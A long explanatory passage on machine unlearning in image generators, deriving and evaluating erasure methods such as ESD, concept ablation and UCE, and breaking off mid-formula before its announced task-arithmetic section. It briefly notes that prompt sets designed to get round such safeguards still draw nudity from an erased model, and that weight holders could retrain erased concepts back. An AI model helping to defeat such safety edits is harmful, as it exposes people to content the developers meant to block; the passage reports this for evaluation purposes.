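# Unlearning abstract concepts without data samples: concept erasure in diffusion models and the subtraction of toxic behaviour by task arithmetic

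## What it means to unlearn a concept without examples of it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if part of its training data had never been there. Researchers first pursued it to protect privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, and a company that has already trained a model on that data needs a less expensive remedy than retraining it. The term now also covers broader aims, such as making image generators that produce no nudity or no imitations of living painters, and language models that produce no abuse.

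In image generators, concept erasure means changing the model so that it no longer produces a named concept while the rest of its output stays the same. Nobody can list all the training examples from which a model learned such a concept, so two families of methods try to work without that list. Concept-erasure fine-tuning trains the model a little further, starting from the concept's name. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model to show the unwanted behaviour, records how the weights (the numbers that make up the network) changed, and subtracts that change from the original model's weights.

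### The list of examples and the retrained reference

Ordinary unlearning starts from a training set D and a list F of the items in it that the model should forget. Researchers call F the forget set. The surest remedy is to strike F from the data and train a new model from scratch on what is left, D ∖ F. That new model is the retrained reference, and every cheaper method aims to land close to it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the condition in a general form, which amounts to

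Dist( L(E), L(R) ) ≤ δ

where E is the edited model and R the retrained one. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so each letter stands for a whole spread of possible models, which L denotes. Dist measures how far apart the two spreads lie, in their weights or in their outputs, and δ is the largest gap that one is willing to accept.

A model can meet this condition and still do well on the items it was meant to forget. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a shape classifier whose forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without these three items still recognises the circles, because many others remain in the data, but it fails on the star, which had few others like it. Likewise, if a training set held a million nude pictures, a model retrained without a thousand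 of them would draw nudity about as well as before.

The standard works when the training items carry labels. *Designing to Forget* (2026) removes classes five at a time from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten labelled classes, and measures how far the edited model's images lie from those of an "oracle" that never saw the classes. Even with labels, the standard is demanding. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference in which entrants had to make 512 edited copies of a small network, trained on pictures of faces, match 512 retrained copies that the organisers kept secret. On the organisers' score, the retrained networks reached about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12, and gradient ascent, which trains the network to do worse on the forget set, about 0.06. For large models, retraining can be too expensive to make the comparison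 at all. *UNO* (2025) omits it for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, because it would have required training an image generator from scratch.

### Why nudity and toxicity have no list

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) set out to erase nudity and artists' styles from Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. They point out that earlier unlearning methods assume the unwanted knowledge comes from an identifiable set of training items, whereas a visual concept may come from a "large and unknown subset" of the data. For version 2.0, the makers of Stable Diffusion tried to find that subset by filtering explicit images out of a collection of five billion, then trained a new model from scratch. The training took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and the model still produced explicit images.

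Liu sorts unlearning methods into five classes, and the sorting shows where such concepts belong:

- Exact unlearning produces what retraining would have produced. One scheme splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the model whose part held the unwanted item.
- Unlearning through differential privacy adds noise during training, so that no single item makes much difference to the finished model and there is little to take out later.
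- Empirical unlearning with a known example space takes the finished model and adjusts it by further training, with the items to forget on a list. The NeurIPS entries were of this class.
- Empirical unlearning with an unknown example space covers requests to forget a concept, a fact or a piece of knowledge that nobody can tie to a set of items.
- Some developers just ask: they instruct a capable language model, in its prompt, to pretend ignorance.

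Nudity and toxicity fall under the unknown example space, where Liu identifies two difficulties. The first is scope. An artist who wants a style removed can send samples, but cannot collect every picture of theirs on the internet, let alone other people's adaptations. The second is entailment, or what else the model must unlearn along with the target. Liu wonders whether a model that unlearns Joe Biden must also unlearn the colour of his cat. Yoon and colleagues raise the same question about behaviour, asking whether a model that is meant to forget how to help with bomb-making should withhold only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well. The answer depends on the application's policy rather than on a dataset, so they would stop calling such edits unlearning.

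Triantafillou and colleagues try to keep the retrained model as the reference by enlarging the set of data to be removed. Let G be every item in the training data D that shows the behaviour, and let F be the few examples the developer has. The edited model should then match a model trained on D ∖ G. This defines success exactly, but as they grant, a developer may be unable to specify G, and F does not determine which behaviour it represents. A photograph of a nude bather, for example, could represent nudity, bathing or summer. With large language models, developers often do not know whether their examples were in the training data. A partial list of the relevant data can also be much less useful than its size suggests. The same paper cites experiments with corrupted training data in which methods that relied on a complete list of the corrupted items failed catastrophically when the list was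 only partial.

Even if a developer could afford to retrain a model and was willing to list the examples to delete, the result would be arbitrary. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) show this with Spider-Man in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Deleting the copyrighted pictures leaves people in Halloween costumes, while deleting comic books, spiders and everything red and blue removes far more than Spider-Man. Their other example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted drawings of Mickey Mouse, but it did include personal photographs in which the character appears, and the model can draw something close to him.

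Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, conclude that matching a retrained model is the wrong aim for generative models. Besides the computation that retraining requires, they give two reasons: weights that resemble the retrained model's do not guarantee that the concept stays out of the output, and the concept can survive in paraphrases and associations after the exact items have gone. They want developers to specify where the target may appear and what must stay unchanged. Researchers use cruder tests in practice. According to *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), they compare a classifier's accuracy with that of a retrained model, and for sexual content they run a detector over the generated images. The detector's count is useful, but it depends on somebody's definition of sexual content and does not show how far the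 edited model is from one that was never trained on the concept.

### Four meanings of "without data"

Papers use "without data" for quite different situations. As an analogy, suppose a restaurant owner wants a cook to stop making the food so hot.

| What is missing | What the developer still uses | In the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Behaviour examples collected elsewhere: items that show the concept, whether or not the model saw them in training | The owner cannot bring back the meals on which the cook learned, so she buys hot dishes from other kitchens and tells the cook to avoid anything like them |
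| Collected behaviour examples | Examples that a person or another model makes to order | She buys nothing, and has a second cook prepare hot dishes from a written description |
| Everything except what the model generates itself | The concept's name and the model's own output | She asks the cook for a hot dish and corrects what arrives |
| Examples of any kind | The concept's name and a calculation on the weights | Nobody cooks; she changes the order pad so that "hot" now means "mild" |

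A developer who collects hate speech from the internet to unlearn harmful behaviour, one of Liu's examples, lacks only the model's training examples. Gandikota and colleagues need much less, since they train Stable Diffusion on partly formed images that it generates itself. The methods that need the least data don't use even those images. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of "closed-form" edits that calculate new weights directly, without rounds of training.

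In name-only erasure, the user supplies a word or phrase but no images or texts. The term covers both methods that generate their own examples and methods that use none. Some methods are hard to classify because they need no collected images but much more than a name. In the approach that Cai and colleagues propose, the image generator makes all the pictures, but the developer also prepares 400 text prompts for each broad concept, each paired with a matching prompt that omits the concept.

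### What makes a concept abstract

Here, a concept is abstract if it has no fixed appearance or wording, its boundaries are unclear, and what counts as an example of it depends on context. For instance, reasonable people disagree over whether a marble statue is nudity. A slur may be toxic when shouted at a stranger but not when quoted in a court report.

Cai and colleagues focus on the problem that some concepts have no fixed appearance. They contrast narrow concepts, such as the cartoon character Pikachu or Elon Musk's face, with broad ones such as violence, which can appear as bloodshed, a gunfight or a riot. Listing every form of violence would be impractical. When they used two existing methods to erase violence, the methods mostly suppressed bloodshed, and the models still generated gunfights and riots.

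On these grounds, we can roughly order the targets of erasure from concrete to abstract. Objects come first, since one parachute looks much like another. An artist's style has no fixed shape and can apply to any subject, but it has a name and a recognisable look. Nudity involves body parts that a detector can find, though people can disagree about what counts as nudity. Violence has no such identifying parts, because a riot and a gunfight may share no visible element. Toxicity in text comes last because it depends on who is speaking to whom and about what.

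Sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear, is at the far end of this range. Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on the user's opinion and the truth, so "You are quite right" is sycophantic in one conversation and correct in another. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) expect unlearning to struggle with such targets. They argue that it best suits specific, identifiable data points, and that removing selected pieces of knowledge cannot reliably change a model's values because those values emerge from its broad knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues add that some general capabilities, such as edge detection in images, may not come from any natural subset of the training data. If so, there is no ideal list of examples to remove for those capabilities, and the same is probably true of sycophancy.

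The order is a matter of judgement. *GrOCE* (2025), for example, classes a smile as abstract, along with violence, monsters and nudity, though a smile's appearance is about as fixed as a parachute's. The order also doesn't reliably predict how hard a concept is to erase. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that on ordinary prompts every method did well on nudity and struggled with violence, and attributes the difference to the "more complex semantic structure" of violence. But the comparison used different detectors for the two concepts, which may account for some of the difference.

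Cai and colleagues report figures from a single detector, which give the opposite result for the method of Gandikota and colleagues. The method cut the share of flagged images from 54.5% to 16.4% on sexual prompts and from 40.1% to 6.3% on violent ones. Cai and colleagues took the figures for the edited model from an earlier paper, so neither result is conclusive. It seems safest to treat abstractness as a property of the concept, and the difficulty of erasing it as also dependent on the prompts and the detector.

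### How the two kinds of model work

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of several dozen steps. At step t, a neural network takes the partly formed image xₜ and the text prompt c and estimates the noise in xₜ. This estimate is called the noise prediction and written ε(xₜ, c, t). In training, the developer adds known noise to a real picture and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between that noise and the prediction. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image and decompresses the result at the end.

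The prompt affects the image through cross-attention layers. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car made from different prompts, only one of which contained the word "car". The cross-attention layers contributed to the car when the word was in the prompt. The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed in both cases. So editing the cross-attention layers mainly changes how a word affects the image, whereas editing other layers can change the image whatever the prompt.

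Left to itself, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's hold. At each step the network makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

ε̃ = ε(xₜ, t) + α · [ ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, t) ]

Here ε(xₜ, t) is the prediction without a prompt, and α is the guidance scale. With α = 1 the formula returns the prediction made with the prompt. Larger values overshoot it, and Cai and colleagues use 7.5 in most of their experiments. If the prediction at some point in the image is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. With a minus sign in front of the bracket, the formula pushes the picture away from c, and Gandikota and colleagues train this reversed push into the weights.

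A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In this scheme, toxicity is the model's tendency to assign abusive continuations a higher probability than its developers want, rather than a separate part of the model. That probability depends on all the preceding words.

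Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on a small amount of new data or towards a new objective. It starts from the model's current weights, so the model keeps most of its abilities, and the developer can update all the weights or only those of chosen layers. Task arithmetic subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights to get a task vector, which the developer can add to a model or subtract from it.

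### Scores for the output that should stay

Three measures recur in the experiments. The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, using CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts into a shared space; higher is better. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far the distribution of a model's images is from that of real images; lower is better. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a language model gives to the tokens of a text; lower is better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

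Researchers mostly use these measures to detect collateral damage, the loss of quality on concepts that were meant to stay. A model with a good FID may still draw nudity on request. Even if a detector finds no nudity in the model's images, the concept may only be suppressed, meaning that the model no longer shows it under ordinary use but can still produce it. Removal means that the model has lost what it needs to produce the concept. Researchers can't distinguish suppression from removal with ordinary prompts, so they also use probes, which test whether an edited model can still produce the erased concept under unusual conditions.

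## Erasing nudity, artists' styles and objects from Stable Diffusion by name

Gandikota and colleagues presented Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2023. The method needs only the name of the unwanted concept, and it changes the weights of a finished model in a thousand short training steps. Until then, developers who wanted to keep a concept out of an image generator's output had filtered the training data, run a classifier over the finished pictures, or steered the model away from the concept during generation, as *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) did. Much of the later work builds on ESD. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) treats ESD's training target as the standard formulation for diffusion models and adapts it to generators that build a picture token by token, as a language model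 builds a text.

ESD trains only the network that predicts the noise. It does not change the networks that encode the prompt and decompress the finished picture.

### Deriving the training target

Gandikota and colleagues start from the spread of pictures that they want the edited model to produce. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model generates picture x without a prompt, and P(c|x) the probability, according to that same model, that picture x shows the concept c. The edited model should then follow

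P′(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and η is the erasure strength, a positive number that the developer chooses. Suppose the original model is equally likely to generate two pictures, one with a 90% probability of showing nudity and the other with a 1% probability. The edited model should generate the second picture 90 times as often as the first at η = 1, and 729,000 times as often at η = 3. The formula makes nudity rare but not impossible. The blogger tuananhbui89 lists this as one of the method's limitations in *Erasing Undesired Concepts from Diffusion Models*.

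Stable Diffusion has no component that computes P(c|x), but Bayes' rule expresses it through quantities that the model does handle:

P(c|x) = P(x|c) · P(c) / P(x)

Here P(x|c) is the probability of picture x when the prompt is c. Putting this into the first formula and taking logarithms gives

log P′(x) = log P(x) − η · [ log P(x|c) + log P(c) − log P(x) ] + constant

The next step is to take the gradient with respect to x, written ∇, which is the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the log-probability fastest. P(c) and the constant do not depend on the picture, so they disappear:

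∇log P′(x) = ∇log P(x) − η · [ ∇log P(x|c) − ∇log P(x) ]

A diffusion model's noise prediction estimates such a gradient, multiplied by a negative number that depends only on the step t. (Taking away the predicted noise moves the picture towards more probable ones, hence the negative sign.) Every term has the same multiplier, so it cancels. With ε* for the noise prediction of the original model, the target becomes

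target = ε*(xₜ, t) − η · [ ε*(xₜ, c, t) − ε*(xₜ, t) ]

or the unprompted prediction minus η times the difference between the prompted and the unprompted one.

This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with a scale of −η. As *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains, guidance at the usual scales, above 1, can make the model follow the prompt more closely but reduce variety. ESD trains the model's weights to steer away from the erased concept, so negative guidance isn't needed when generating images.

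The training departs from the derivation in one respect, as the same blogger points out in a walk-through of the paper. The derivation describes what the edited model should generate without a prompt, but the training applies that target to the model's prediction when the prompt is the concept's name. ESD therefore directly trains only the model's response to that name. How much the edit affects other prompts depends on which weights the training changes.

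### One training step

The developer makes two copies of Stable Diffusion, freezes one and edits the other. A copy of the training script published as *train esd class* shows what happens in each step:

1. The program draws random noise and picks a random stopping point in the 50-step process. The edited copy receives the concept's name as its prompt, with a guidance scale of 3, and removes noise up to that point. The result is a partly formed picture.
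2. The frozen original makes two noise predictions for this picture, one with the name and one with an empty prompt, and the program combines them into the target.
3. The edited copy makes one prediction for the same picture, with the name as its prompt.
4. The program computes the squared difference between this prediction and the target and adjusts the edited copy's weights slightly to shrink it.

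Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, with one picture per step. The model generates its own training material, so nobody has to collect or label nude pictures. ESD also takes its definition of "nudity" from the frozen original model, as whatever the word adds to that model's noise predictions. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified this difference tenfold and decoded it into a picture, they could see the textures and shapes of the style or object. If a model had learned nothing under a given name, its predictions with and without the name would differ little, and ESD would have almost nothing to reverse.

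Generating the training pictures with the edited copy may weaken the later steps. Those pictures presumably show less of the concept as the edit progresses, so the copy is trained less on clear examples of it. Gandikota and colleagues also tried the method with a real picture instead of a generated one. They added noise to Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and trained on that, which erased the painting with little effect on Van Gogh's style in general. However, erasing several paintings this way altered the model's versions of other famous paintings. A single picture is a much narrower target than a name, but this approach requires having the picture.

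### The target in numbers

A noise prediction consists of thousands of numbers, and a single one is enough to show the effect. Say that at some point in the picture the original model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity". At η = 1 the target is

0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1

The word "nudity" raised the prediction by 0.3 before training, and lowers it by 0.3 after successful training. Guidance multiplies this shift. At a scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45, and the edited model's is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05. A higher guidance scale therefore moves the edited model's prediction further away from nudity when a user prompts for it.

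| | Prediction with the prompt "nudity" | After guidance at scale 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 2.45 |
| Edited, η = 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Edited, η = 1 | −0.1 | −2.05 |
| Edited, η = 3 | −0.7 | −6.55 |
| Edited, η = 10 | −2.8 | −22.3 |

At η = 0, the name has the same effect as an empty prompt. A programmer commented in the training script that this simpler target "works the best", but gave no supporting figures.

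The table holds the unprompted prediction fixed at 0.2, but it can change in real training. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), a single network makes both the prompted and unprompted predictions, and the unprompted one is its output for an empty prompt. Training that network to respond differently to "nudity" can also change its response to an empty prompt or to "a golf ball". ESD's training objective has no term to prevent this.

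### Which layers to train

Gandikota and colleagues propose two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, and ESD-u trains most of the other layers.

ESD-x suits a named style because people who want an imitation of an artist usually type the artist's name. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-x, it disappeared mainly from pictures whose prompts named him. ESD-u also removed features of his style from pictures in the manner of other painters, and an artist who wants to stop imitations has no claim on those pictures.

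Stable Diffusion often generates nudity even when the prompt has no word for it. Schramowski and colleagues gave it prompts of the form "Japanese body" or "Nigerian body" for 50 countries and generated 100 pictures for each. A detector found explicit nudity in 35% of the pictures on average and in more than 75% of those for Japan. An edit tied to the word "nudity" could easily miss such cases, so Gandikota and colleagues use ESD-u to erase nudity. In their comparison on prompts from the sexual category of a public test set, automatic classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's pictures as inappropriate, 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u, with η = 3 in both edits. ESD-u also did better than ESD-x in *ScaleErasure* (2026), which concerns a different kind of generator, one that builds up a picture from coarse to fine. The count of exposed body parts fell from 1,042 to 466 with ESD-x and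 to 296 with ESD-u.

*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) disputes the explanation. It argues that a developer can reduce nudity without training the layers outside cross-attention, and speculates that the reversed target limits ESD. It adds that other methods that push away from a concept, including negative prompts, also struggled to reduce nudity beyond a certain point.

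ESD-x can also partly erase a concept under a name that was not in its training prompt. Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then asked for the tower by its usual name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 pictures from the original model and in an average of 38 of 100 from the edited models.

### Nudity on 4,703 prompts

For their main test, Gandikota and colleagues needed prompts that lead to nudity whether or not they mention it. They used I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues had assembled from real users' prompts. Schramowski's team chose seven categories of inappropriate content, including sexual content, and described them with 26 keywords and phrases, such as "nudity" and "sexual acts". They entered each keyword into Lexica, a website that stores Stable Diffusion pictures with their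 prompts, and took the prompts of the top 250 results. Lexica uses CLIP to rank pictures by how well they match the search term, so a prompt could enter the set because of its picture rather than its text. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. A toxicity scorer for text rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, so a filter on offensive words would have let nearly all of them through.

Gandikota and colleagues generated one picture per prompt and ran the results through NudeNet, an openly available detector of particular body parts, covered or exposed. They counted nine of its exposed classes. NudeNet flagged 796 of the original model's pictures (17%). After ESD-u with η = 1, it flagged 134 (3%), a reduction of 83%. It flagged 417 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers had retrained it on filtered data.

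Both models received the same prompts and the same random starting noise, so the drop from 796 to 134 is good evidence that nudity became much rarer on prompts of this kind. However, the detector also counts body parts that people commonly bare in public. The nine exposed classes in *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) include feet, armpits and bellies, and in *ScaleErasure* these three account for 711 of the original model's 1,042 detections. Including them does not seem to inflate the reduction, since in the same experiment ESD-u cut detections of exposed female breasts by 73% and detections of all kinds by 72%.

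Counts from different papers are hard to compare because researchers set the detector differently, and an edited model that looks nearly clean under one rule could look rather poor under another. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts any exposed body part once the detector's confidence passes 0.45. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) requires 0.7 and counts only the anus, genitals and female breasts. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitals when they tested their method on I2P.

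The detector also makes mistakes. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that it raised too many false alarms for male genitals, checked those pictures by hand, and found that ESD had removed all the genitals. In *TEA* (2026), NudeNet flagged 67.9% of one set of pictures from FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, while a second classifier, LlavaGuard, rated only 11.5% of the same pictures as sexually unsafe. FLUX draws skin in more realistic detail, which may set off a detector of body parts. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the usual measures, including nudity detectors, do not accurately reflect what unlearning has done to a model.

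Even a perfect nudity detector would not show what had replaced the nudity, because a clothed bather, an empty beach and a smear of colour would all pass. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD lowered nudity scores, but that the edited model's pictures no longer kept to the original prompt and composition. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) separately counts pictures with no recognisable person. These made up between 4% and 8% of ESD's output on four sets of prompts, so most of its pictures still contained somebody.

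### What a stronger push costs

Gandikota and colleagues trained three nudity-erased models with different values of η and used each to generate 1,000 images of each of ten objects, such as a golf ball and a chain saw. They then used a classifier with 1,000 possible classes to identify the objects. They also measured FID (lower is better) for two of the models on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The original model scored 14.50.

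| η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on objects | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | not reported |

Raising η from 1 to 3 removes another five percentage points of the nudity and doubles the damage to objects. Raising it to 10 removes four more points and more than doubles the damage again. At these rates, about 134 pictures from the I2P prompts would still be flagged at η = 1, 96 at η = 3 and 64 at η = 10.

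The formula at the start of the derivation suggests why the side effects grow so steeply. The original model might give one picture of a golf ball a 1% probability of showing nudity and another a 0.1% probability. No viewer would call either picture nude, yet at η = 10 the formula multiplies the second picture's probability relative to the first by ten billion. Once nudity has become rare, raising η further mostly favours some harmless pictures over others because of tiny differences in how strongly the model associates them with nudity.

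The standard quality scores did not reflect some of this damage. At η = 1 the FID was slightly better than the original model's, even though objects had become harder to recognise. Gandikota and colleagues think this may be because COCO contains no nudity, so a model without nudity fits it better. The CLIP score barely changed, from 0.1592 to 0.1585 at η = 1 and 0.1586 at η = 3. Since real photographs scored only 0.1561 on the same test, differences of this size mean very little. The object test is more informative because it measures whether the model still draws particular things it used to draw.

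Gandikota and colleagues let the choice of η depend on the application, though all the edited weights they released, for nudity and six artistic styles, use η = 1. A developer erasing nudity from a model for children may accept η = 10, but one serving professional illustrators probably won't.

### Five styles and thirteen raters

For artistic styles, Gandikota and colleagues chose targets that Stable Diffusion's users were reportedly imitating: the artists Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng, and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. They erased each one by name with ESD-x at η = 1. No detector existed for most of these styles, so they had people judge the results.

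Thirteen participants gave about 170 ratings each. For each rating, a participant saw five real works by an artist and a sixth picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the sixth was also by that artist. The sixth picture was a real work by the artist, a work by a similar human artist, an imitation by the original model, or a picture generated using a method meant to suppress the style. The study compared ESD-x with Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts, which both steer the model away from the artist's name during generation.

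| Source of the picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The artist | 3.85 |
| The original model, imitating the artist | 3.21 |
| A similar human artist | 3.16 |
| Negative prompt with the artist's name | 2.22 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion with the artist's name | 2.00 |
| ESD-x with the artist erased | 1.12 |

The participants were uncertain when rating the unedited pictures. They gave real works only 3.85 out of 5, and rated the model's imitations about as highly as works by a similar human artist. Given this uncertainty, the gap between 3.21 and 1.12 is very large. The margin of error on the 1.12 is 0.06, and the result would hold even if the margin were much wider.

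A rating of 1.12 means that the participants were almost certain that the picture was not by the artist. They did not judge its quality or whether it still showed what the prompt described, so a ruined picture would get a 1, as would a competent landscape in an anonymous style. Gandikota and colleagues observe that content and composition survived, and support this with example pictures.

The study also tested whether erasing one artist's style damaged others, by having people rate pictures in the style of an artist who had not been erased. The average ratings were 2.92 for ESD-x, 2.50 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.44 for negative prompts, against 3.21 for the unedited model. ESD-x interfered least with the other styles, but it is hard to tell how much it interfered, because the ratings for ESD-x and the unedited model have margins of 0.18 and 0.15. Thirteen raters is also a small number,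 even if each rates many pictures, because one person's habits affect all of that person's answers.

A second measure, LPIPS, suggests that the other styles did change. It uses a neural network to score how different two pictures look, with higher scores for greater differences. Gandikota and colleagues applied it to pictures that the model made from the same prompt and noise before and after an edit. For the five modern styles and five famous painters, the average score was 0.375 when the prompt named the erased artist and 0.21 when it named another. By this measure, pictures in the styles that were meant to stay changed a little more than half as much as those in the erased style. LPIPS registers any visible change, though, so a picture can score high and still be a convincing imitation of Rembrandt.

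### Ten object classes

Gandikota and colleagues also used ESD-u at η = 1 to erase ten kinds of object, each from its own copy of the model. They generated 500 pictures of every class from every model with the prompt "an image of a [class name]". On average, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of the pictures, down from 78.2% before erasure. For the nine classes each model was meant to keep, the average fell from 78.2% to 63.2%.

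| Erased class | Erased class: before → after | Other nine classes: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% → 0.4% | 75.8% → 49.4% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% → 5.8% | 76.1% → 65.6% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% → 10.4% | 77.4% → 51.5% |
| Parachute | 98.0% → 23.8% | 76.0% → 65.4% |
| Church | 73.8% → 54.2% | 78.7% → 71.6% |

Erasing the French horn removed it almost completely and did the most damage to the other classes, while erasing the church lowered its score by only 20 points and did the least damage. The same η can therefore produce very different edits, and a developer who knows only the concept's name cannot predict how much of it an edit will remove or how much the other classes will suffer.

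Training the model to erase churches mostly removed the crosses and left the buildings. Parachutes lost their ribs but often stayed recognisable. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) likewise lists the partial removal of churches as a limitation of ESD-u. Perhaps the word "church" mainly contributes the features that distinguish a church from other old stone buildings, so reversing its effect removes little else. The experiments described here did not test this explanation, and the classifier may also tend to label any building with a steeple as a church.

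ESD removed 83% of the detected nudity but only about a quarter of the recognisable churches, even though churches are the more concrete target. However, the two figures come from different detectors and different kinds of prompt. The object prompts asked for the erased class outright, while few I2P prompts explicitly ask for nudity.

### The claim about users who hold the weights

Gandikota and colleagues state in their abstract that the edit "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Their project page more cautiously calls it "not easy to circumvent". They argue that earlier safeguards were separate from the model. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit pictures, which anyone running the model at home could switch off by changing the code. Safe Latent Diffusion is a step in the generation program that a user can leave out. ESD changes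 the weights themselves, so there is no such step to remove.

That argument is sound, but it covers only users who look for something to switch off. A user who has the weights can also train them further, and the paper describes no attempt to bring back an erased concept that way. All its tests use ordinary prompts, so they don't show whether a concept was removed or only suppressed. Whether users can get around the erasure matters less for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because its original weights were already public and a user who wanted nudity could run those instead. It matters more for a developer who erases a concept before first releasing a model.

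Some users can get nudity from an erased model without access to its weights. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports nudity in 9% to 31% of ESD's pictures on four sets of prompts that other researchers designed to get round such safeguards.

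## Redirecting a concept's name to a substitute

ESD trains a model to steer away from a concept without specifying what the model should draw instead. In other methods, the developer chooses a substitute in advance. The edited model responds to "Van Gogh", for example, as it would to "painting", so a user who asks for olive trees in the style of Van Gogh gets an ordinary painting of olive trees.

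### Fine-tuning towards the substitute

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, redirect a name by further training. To erase Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, they choose "cat" as the substitute, which they call the anchor concept. The procedure has four steps:

1. ChatGPT writes 200 prompts that contain the word "cat", and Stable Diffusion generates 1,000 pictures from them.
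2. The program makes a second version of each prompt, with "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat".
3. It adds noise to one of the pictures, and the network makes a noise prediction with each version of the prompt.
4. It holds the prediction for "cat" fixed and adjusts the weights so that the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" moves towards it.

With c for the target and s for the substitute, the training shrinks

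‖ ε(xₜ, c, t) − ε(xₜ, s, t) ‖

If "cat" gives a prediction of 0.3 at some point in the picture and "Grumpy Cat" gives 0.5, the new target for "Grumpy Cat" is 0.3. The target never goes beyond the substitute's prediction, so there is no erasure strength η to set. The training uses no pictures of Grumpy Cat. Because the erased name contains the word "cat", Kumari and colleagues can add a term that keeps training the model on ordinary cats.

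They compared redirection with a form of gradient ascent on generated pictures of the target. With longer training, gradient ascent made the model's pictures increasingly noisy. When the target was the robot R2D2, it also damaged the model's pictures of BB8, another robot from the same films, more than redirection did.

The clearest figures concern memorised images, which are training pictures that Stable Diffusion copies almost exactly when given a certain caption. The substitutes were paraphrases of the caption that seldom produced the copy, and over eight captions the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. But a single caption is a very narrow target. After Kumari and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, the model still drew *The Starry Night* when the prompt gave its title, and some pictures in Monet's style got slightly worse. They could redirect the title as well, but only after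 someone identified it as a prompt to redirect.

Choosing the substitute also gives the developer some power over users. Kumari and colleagues mention the possibility of replacing Grumpy Cat with Garfield.

### Solving for the new weights

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* introduced UCE, a method that redirects a name without training. The text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding, and every cross-attention layer multiplies this embedding by two matrices. One product, the key, determines where in the picture the token acts, and the other, the value, determines what it contributes there. UCE replaces both matrices and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

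Let W₀ be one of the old matrices and W its replacement. E is the list of concepts to erase, each with an embedding c and a substitute c*, and P is the list of concepts to preserve, with embeddings p. UCE chooses the W that minimises

Σ over E of ‖Wc − W₀c*‖² + Σ over P of ‖Wp − W₀p‖²

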